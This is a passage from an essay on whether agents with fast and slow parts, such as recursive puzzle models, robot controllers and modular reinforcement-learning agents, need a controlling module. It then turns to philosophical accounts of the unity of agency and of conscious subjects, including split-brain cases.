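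TRM still has two speeds because it updates its answer once for every six updates to its notes. Removing the separate answer lowered the score by 15.5 points, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to the network having to store its answer among its notes. On this account, the slow state is the draft solution and has no planning role. But the one-state version lost both the extra storage and the slower schedule, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

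The Sudoku results are easier to interpret than those on ARC-AGI, where scores depend heavily on the procedure around the model. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1 (2025)* reports that 10.75 points of TRM's score came from a vote over a thousand altered copies of each puzzle. TRM solved no puzzles when given a blank or random label instead of the puzzle's own.

### One state with many speeds

A later model does separate speed from storage. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, gave TRM's network a single state made of 512 channels. Each time the network runs, every channel moves part of the way towards the new output:

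$$s_d \leftarrow (1 - a_d)\,s_d + a_d\,o_d.$$

Here $s_d$ is the content of channel $d$, $o_d$ is the network's latest output for it, and $a_d$ is its rate. The rates run from 1, which replaces the content every time, down to 1/49. After thirty further calls to the network, a channel with a rate of 1/49 holds 54% of an output's contribution, while one with a rate of 1/7 holds 1%. All the channels update together, so they differ only in time constant. The network uses every channel, but the program reads the answer only from the slower half.

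| Version | Hard Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| All rates equal to 1 | 55.0 |
| All rates equal to 1/7 | 81.9 |
| Many rates, answer read from every channel | 86.9 |
| Many rates, answer read from slow channels | 91.2 |

In the same setup, TRM solved 88.3% at its best and 77.3% at the end of training. The new model also beat TRM on a collection of other pencil puzzles, but the two were about equal on mazes.

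Giving the channels different speeds therefore seems to help on Sudoku, even with one network, one state and one update rule. The rise from 81.9% to 91.2% combines two changes, varying the speeds and reading from the slow half, because there is no slow half when the rates are equal. Judging by the table, each change seems to account for about half of the rise. That split is uncertain because each figure averages only two training runs, and the two runs in the third row scored 83.4% and 90.5%.

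The benefit may come mainly from reduced memorisation and have little to do with planning. With all rates equal to 1, the network solved over 99% of its training puzzles but only 55% of new ones, so it had largely memorised the training set. Glass and colleagues argue that slow channels make memorising harder, because an output has to persist over many calls before it has much effect on the answer. If they are right, the benefit should shrink when training puzzles are plentiful.

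This design fits the view of one agent with many timescales. It is closer to the continuous spread of time constants in the mouse recordings than to a planner with a subordinate. Someone who favours separate parts could reply that reading the answer from the slow half creates a boundary between the fast and slow halves, since fast channels can affect the answer only through later calls to the network.

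Other work in 2026 is also evidence against needing two modules. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models (2026)* compared five architectures over sixteen rounds of refinement. Plain looped transformers kept improving, as HRM did, while models without the loop did not improve. Glass and colleagues cite an analysis in which a model with only HRM's fast module did about as well as the full model. They also cite a comparison of HRM, TRM and a third model, which found the hierarchy unnecessary and identified keeping the looping state stable as the main difficulty.

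### Slow models and fast hands

Unlike a puzzle, a robot's surroundings can change while it works out what to do. In February 2025, the robot maker Figure announced Helix, a controller for humanoid robots. Its slow part, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, takes in images and text and updates seven to nine times a second. Its fast part, a network of 80 million parameters, issues movement commands 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, released the following month, has a similar design, with parts that update about 10 and 120 times a second.

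A hand moving at half a metre a second travels about 6 cm between updates if there are eight updates a second, and 2.5 mm if there are 200. If a large model guiding the hand can update only eight times a second, something faster has to correct the movement in between. This is a good engineering reason for two speeds, but it depends on how long the large model takes to run. It isn't evidence that the robot would behave worse without a separate fast module if the large model could keep up.

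A simulation could test whether running the large model less often has any benefit beyond saving computation, because an engineer can stop the simulated clock while the model runs at every step. If the robot then did at least as well as with the slow schedule, the slow schedule would only save computation. If it did worse, perhaps because it kept switching plans, the slowness itself would be useful. Sutton, Precup and Singh showed in their work on options that frequently checking whether to switch never hurts a learner with accurate values. Their result suggests the first outcome, but a robot's learned values are seldom accurate.

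In both Helix and HRM, the slow part formally supplies context to the fast part rather than commanding it. Helix's large model passes a list of numbers to the small one, and Figure trains the two together. The small network gets no reward for following those numbers, whereas Dayan and Hinton's managers rewarded obedience. In HRM, the program adds the slow module's state to the fast module's input.

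Context can still work as a command. In Yamashita and Tani's robot, the slow units' starting state determined whether the robot clapped or lifted the block. An engineer could test a newer robot for the same effect by giving its fast network the slow model's signal from a different task. Suppose the robot's task is to pick up a cup, but the signal was recorded when the task was to pick up a plate, and both objects are within reach. If the robot reaches for the plate whatever else is in view, the signal sets its goal. If it does so only when the cup and the plate are equally easy to reach, the signal is more like advice. If it still picks up the cup, but more clumsily, the signal probably carried information about the scene.

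A slow model that passes this test may still not be a controlling part in the full sense. A person usually gives these robots their instructions, so the slow model's target comes from outside the robot. The fast part also doesn't always have to follow the slow part's commands. Brooks's robot could stop for an obstacle regardless of the heading its planner sent.

### Modules for different needs

Other experiments have compared modular agents with single-network agents, without giving the modules different speeds. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an animal on a grid with four resources, such as food and water, in different corners. The animal's internal levels of these resources kept falling, and it had to keep each near a target of 5.

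One version had a single network that learned from a combined reward. The other had four networks, each of which learned from the state of one level. Each network estimated the value of every possible move, and the program added the four estimates and usually took the move with the highest total. For example, if the water module values a step north at 4 and a step east at 1, and the food module values them at 0 and 2, the animal goes north. Nothing ranked the modules or set their targets, and they didn't negotiate. The two versions had about the same number of parameters, and every network used a discount factor of 0.5, so all the modules had the same time horizon.

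The single network did well only after a long initial period of random moves, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the modules takes the place of random exploration. When the water module determines the agent's move, the food module learns about a part of the grid to which it would not have sent the agent. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt (2023)*, the fuller account of this research, adds that modular agents coped better than single networks as the number of needs grew.

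The modular agent also seemed more robust. Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one level at 20, far above its target. The single network then lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

The reward formula may explain part of that failure. Let $d_i$ be the distance of level $i$ from its target. The single network's reward is the fall in $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^4}$, and a module's reward is the fall in its own $d_i^2$. If one level is one unit off and the rest are on target, correcting it gives a reward of 1 in both versions. If another level is stuck 15 units off, the same correction still gives the module 1 but gives the single network only $\sqrt{15^4 + 1} - 15^2$, or about 0.002. Holding one level that far off target therefore almost removed the single network's reward for correcting the others. A fairer comparison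 would reward the single network with the sum of the four modules' rewards, which would show how much of the robustness comes from having separate networks.

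## Whether the parts make up one agent and one conscious subject

Dulberg and colleagues built a simulated animal from four networks with different goals but called the result one agent. A heater and an air conditioner in the same room also have different goals, but few people would call that pair an agent. Philosophers have several accounts of what distinguishes the two cases.

### One body and one life

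The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's identity over time consists only of connections between physical and mental events. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), replied that people have practical reasons to treat themselves as one agent, whatever the metaphysics. A person has only one body to act with. If one half of her brain tries to send her legs to the shop while the other half tries to send them home, she reaches neither place, so the two halves have to settle on one destination. Korsgaard applies the same reasoning to identity over time, writing, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Careers, friendships and even healthy habits take longer than any single decision, so a person also has to act as one agent over time.

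Korsgaard finds a second source of unity in deliberation. Someone deciding whether to buy a cake looks for a reason, as if something over and above her desires were choosing, rather than waiting to see which desire wins. Korsgaard denies that this controlling part has to exist as a separate thing. She compares a nation, which is a people with a shared history, with a state, which is a people who have given certain decisions authority over them all. A nation can become a state by acquiring a constitution, without gaining an extra citizen. In the same way, a person needs a way of choosing that she treats as her own.

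Korsgaard's account therefore requires authority, but a procedure can have it without any part ruling the others. She allows that the strongest desire may in fact always win, as it would with a neutral selector in the basal ganglia.

Parts that share a body need to cooperate, but it doesn't follow that they are one agent. Some conjoined twins share a body below the neck, and each controls one arm and one leg. They have to coordinate to walk, yet they are two people. Korsgaard could answer that the twins are one agent for the purpose of walking, since she accepts that agents come in different sizes, but that they have two lives to lead. Her account would then depend mostly on the idea of having one life, which is hard to explain without assuming that one person is leading it.

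### Plans that last

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans that are usually incomplete. The walker may plan to go to the shop and leave the route for later. Her plan settles whether to go, so she doesn't reconsider the errand at every corner, and it rules out conflicting plans. Lasting plans bind an agent over time because each day's decisions start from what earlier ones settled.

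A plan has a long time constant and sets targets for faster processes, so it resembles the slow part in a hierarchy. But it is a state that the walker can revise if she twists her ankle, not a part whose targets are not set by anything else. Bratman's answer allows a ruling planner like Thaler and Shefrin's but does not require one.

It also can't be the whole answer. A cat seems to be one agent without plans that last for weeks, and people can share plans without becoming one agent. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* discusses how to explain joint activities, such as building a boat together, using only the planning abilities of individuals, without assuming a group agent. If two boatbuilders with interlocking plans are still two agents, it is unclear why interlocking plans should make a person's Monday self and Friday self one agent.

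One possible reply is that the boatbuilders have to agree only about the boat. One builder can plan to spend July in Spain while the other plans to spend it in Norway, and neither has made a mistake. A single person with both plans would have to drop one. On this view, plans unify an agent because all of that agent's plans have to fit together.

### Rational unity at any size

The philosopher Carol Rovane builds her account on that demand. In *Group Agency and Individualism* (2014), she holds that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to working out what would be best given everything thought from one point of view. This involves resolving contradictions, identifying the options, and drawing out what the beliefs and values jointly imply. An agent may fail at this often. The man who paid to swap his fruit in a circle still counts as one agent if he sees the thirty pence as the price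 of a mistake he ought to correct.

This commitment need not be limited to a single human body. Rovane describes how her department at Columbia University reviewed its requirements for a PhD. Separate votes on each requirement could have produced an incoherent set, because colleagues who voted the same way might have had different reasons. The department instead pooled everyone's considerations and tried to work out what followed from them together. For example, a weak language requirement might do little good, while a strong one would take time from philosophy. If the department rejected a weak one as useless, it had to ask whether the same reasoning applied to logic.

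Rovane opposed every standard requirement except the dissertation, but she had to help weigh the others. She concludes that this part of her thinking belonged to the department's point of view, so her own point of view did not include her whole mental life. According to *The Bounds of Agency*, a Metapsychology review of one of her earlier books, Rovane also holds that a single human being contains several persons when different parts pursue their own unifying projects and each commits itself to being rational.

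This account needs no controlling part either. Rovane points out that she was not the dictator of her department, and pooling considerations gives nobody the last word. But the account requires every consideration to reach a common discussion, and many of a walker's fast processes cannot contribute to one. A calf muscle's reflex, for example, involves no reasons, so on Rovane's account it would belong to the agent as equipment, much as a photocopier belongs to the department. Since she confines her account to agents that can reflect, it also leaves open what unifies a rat or a robot.

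### A group without a dictator

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit asked whether a group can be both rational and responsive to its members. Their example, from legal scholarship, is a court of three judges. Under the law, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
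| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority judgments contradict the law. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two premises, which makes the defendant liable, or only on the conclusion, which clears the defendant. Neither method makes any judge a dictator.

Voting on the premises can commit a group to something every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger was serious, the device was effective and the loss was bearable. Each doubts a different one of these, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but every premise has two supporters. If they go by the premises, they will give up the pay rise. The compromise discount factor in Jackson and Yariv's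 theorem has the same defect, because it keeps the coalition consistent but sometimes overrules every part.

List and Pettit prove that no procedure for combining members' judgments can always produce a complete and consistent set while meeting three conditions. The procedure must work for every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike, and settle every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' votes on that proposition. Making one member a dictator would guarantee consistency but violate equal treatment. A group can remain consistent without a dictator if it gives up the last condition and lets some questions take priority over others.

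Priority matters most when decisions come at different times. In another of their examples, a political party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party has three members, must balance its budget, and votes on the three questions in the same pattern as the judges. Its two promises now commit it to cuts that most members oppose. If it had first decided to protect other spending and then to cut taxes, it would have had to refuse the increase for defence, although most members wanted one. The order of the questions determines the policy, so someone who sets the agenda could steer the party without having a vote. Such a coalition has no dictator, but the part that sets its agenda may come close to being a controller.

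Rovane reports that List and Pettit later recommended measures such as straw polls and careful ordering of votes. She objects that people who vote together for different reasons will probably disagree on the next issue, so the group's decisions won't form a rational pattern. A method that reliably followed reasons would be deliberation rather than voting. Her objection is persuasive for philosophy departments, but a brain's fast and slow parts may be unable to deliberate together. A good rule for combining their outputs may be all that is available.

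### Goals that help prediction

Kulveit's test for agency is whether describing a system by its goals helps to predict it. The test doesn't require deliberation or votes, and it applies to a collection of parts as readily as to a single part. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he pointed out to Filan that "the cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical description of the cat.

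Brooks's robot passes this test easily. Describing it as heading for the far end of the room while avoiding people predicts most of its movements, although no module in it controls all the others. The heater and the air conditioner do worse, because although each has a simple goal, attributing a goal to the pair predicts nothing beyond what their two settings already predict.

Whether the parts count as one agent can depend on how far ahead we want to predict. If we know that the walker is going to the shop, we can predict roughly where she will be over the next twenty minutes. In the instant after a jolt to her foot, the state of her calf muscles is more informative. At the bakery door, it may help to describe two competing interests. The number of agents can therefore vary with the purpose of the description, which Kulveit can accept.

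The test also doesn't show what kind of relationship holds the parts together. Kulveit's example is a cult whose members approve of what they are doing and want what the cult wants. Looking only at preferences would reveal no conflict, yet he thinks the members have lost some of their agency to the group. In a family that works well, by contrast, both the family and its members may gain. So a successful prediction is equally compatible with a ruling part, a bargain of the kind Ngo describes, or neither.

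None of these accounts requires a controlling part, though Korsgaard's comes closest because it requires that some decisions have authority. The accounts also don't settle how many conscious subjects an agent contains, meaning how many points of view from which experience feels like something.

### Whether the conscious stage is a controller

One influential theory of consciousness combines fast, parallel processes with a slower, shared one. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that many unconscious specialists in the brain work in parallel and exchange information through a "global workspace", which has little capacity and handles one thing at a time. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and is broadcast to the rest of the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later added "ignition", a sudden rise in synchronised activity that spreads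 to distant areas. Ignition typically takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, so if each new content needs its own ignition, the workspace can change its contents only about five to ten times a second.

Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021), in *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, liken the workspace to the small group who run an organisation. They searched for it in scans of about a thousand people at rest and during seven tasks. In each condition, they looked for a tightly connected set of regions that received the most information from elsewhere and sent out the least. Eight regions belonged to this set at rest and in every task, including the left precuneus (towards the back of the brain), the right hippocampus and the right amygdala. None is in the prefrontal cortex, the usual candidate for a controller.

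Deco and colleagues chose the workspace regions partly because they receive much and send little, so that pattern isn't an independent finding and doesn't show that the senses control the workspace. Their better evidence comes from a simulated brain, in which removing ten core regions disrupted the flow of information much more than removing other regions. The difference was significant when five regions were removed, but not when four were. The simulation matched the measured flow only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.6. Even a perfect match would show only that the regions are important for communication, not that they set targets for the rest of the brain.

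Whether the workspace controls anything depends on what determines its contents. If the strongest signal always gets in, the workspace only selects a signal and makes it available to the other processes. A plan that got in might then favour signals that suit it, and so govern the other processes for as long as it stayed there. In that case the plan would be in control, not the workspace, because the next content could replace the plan.

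### One grain of time

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory connects timescales and subjects more closely. It assigns a system a quantity, $\Phi$ (phi), which measures roughly how much the system as a whole constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts do separately. The value of $\Phi$ depends on how long an interval we treat as a single moment.

Suppose that neuron B fires only after neuron A has fired ten times within a tenth of a second. A's influence on B is then almost zero over a single millisecond, but strong and reliable over a tenth of a second. A system can therefore have its highest $\Phi$ at a fairly coarse grain.

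The theory's argument for a single grain starts from experience, which seems to have definite contents and to pass at a definite pace. A person who hears a tune doesn't also seem to have a separate experience of each millisecond, or one experience that takes in the whole afternoon. According to the theory, the physical system behind the experience must therefore also have definite boundaries and one grain, and these are the ones at which $\Phi$ is highest. If a brain had a $\Phi$ of 2 at one millisecond, 9 at a hundred milliseconds and 3 at ten seconds, it would be conscious only at a hundred milliseconds, so under the theory, fast and slow processes in the same tissue could not be two overlapping subjects.

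A serious objection is that introspection can't support that inference. Even if my experience has a single pace, my brain could also contain an experience with a different pace that I can't access. The rule that only the highest value counts also produces abrupt changes. Suppose that each hemisphere of a brain has a $\Phi$ of 10 and the whole brain has 10.1, so there is one subject. If a slight loss of communication between the hemispheres reduces the whole to 9.9, there are two subjects, though hardly anything inside either hemisphere has changed. A defender can reply that water also freezes abruptly, but freezing has effects that anyone can observe, whereas a second subject might make no noticeable difference to what the person does.

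### Counting subjects in a split brain

Surgeons have reduced communication between the brain's hemispheres. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1971 that the resulting data raise difficulties for the idea of "a single subject of experience and action". The phrase combines being one subject of experience with being one agent, and these may need to be separated.

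Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, considers an experiment in which a patient sees "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. She typically says that she saw "ring", while her left hand picks out a picture of a key. A tempting argument that she has two streams of consciousness starts from the premise that someone who experiences A and B together must have an experience of A and B. The patient shows no sign of having experienced both words. So if she was conscious of each at the same moment, she wasn't conscious of them together.

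Bayne finds this principle plausible but argues against the two-stream conclusion. Most patients can combine information about the motion and relative size of objects on opposite sides, even if they can't combine shape or colour. One patient, N.G., could match a pattern in her left hand with one on her right, although the two patterns reached different hemispheres. Bayne also doubts that it makes sense to say, as a more complicated proposal does, that two experiences can each belong together with a third but not with each other.

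He prefers a "switch" model, in which a patient has one stream that moves between the hemispheres, so the experiences of "key" and "ring" never coincide. If the stream could switch every quarter of a second, a test that gave patients two seconds to respond would not distinguish one switching stream from two simultaneous ones. An experimenter would need evidence of conscious activity in both hemispheres in less time than the stream takes to switch.

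Elizabeth Schechter takes the opposite view in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, arguing that split-brain patients have two minds, though each patient is still one person. She suggests that a patient seems to have one mind partly because observers see one body, one face and one pair of eyes, and people normally count minds by counting bodies. Her point also applies to Kulveit's test. A single set of goals may describe the patient well in daily life even if the patient has two minds, because two minds in one body usually have to go to the same places.

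If Schechter is right about the two minds, a patient can be one agent by everyday practical standards and still contain two conscious subjects. Korsgaard would resist this because she thinks the unity of consciousness is simply the ability to coordinate conscious activities. But she also says that two people who communicate can become a single agent for a particular activity. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs may coordinate perfectly, and so be one agent in her sense, but they are still two subjects because neither feels the strain in the other's arms.

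A single conscious subject can also contribute to two agents. During the meeting about PhD requirements, Rovane presumably had one continuous stream of experience, but on her own account some of her thoughts belonged to the department and others to her.

### Whose interests count, and how often

This matters for ethics because, as Korsgaard observes, utilitarians emphasise the capacity to be pleased or satisfied, while Kantians emphasise people's role as agents. If interests belong to subjects, and a split-brain patient has two subjects who both feel a headache, the headache might count twice. A doctor with one dose of painkiller and two patients in equal pain would then have a reason to treat the one with the split brain. Bayne doubts that one subject can have two identical experiences at once, so if the patient is only one subject, the headache counts once even if both hemispheres register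 it.

Promises and consent depend more on agency than on consciousness. A patient who signs a contract has made one commitment, however many streams of experience she has. A department can also break a promise, but counting its disappointment as well as its members' would count the same feelings twice.

There is even less reason to attribute separate interests to the fast and slow components of an ordinary brain. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model might use a hundred micro-agents to value one reward, but nothing suggests that any of them feels pleasure when the reward arrives. If the animal enjoys its food, that enjoyment should therefore count only once.
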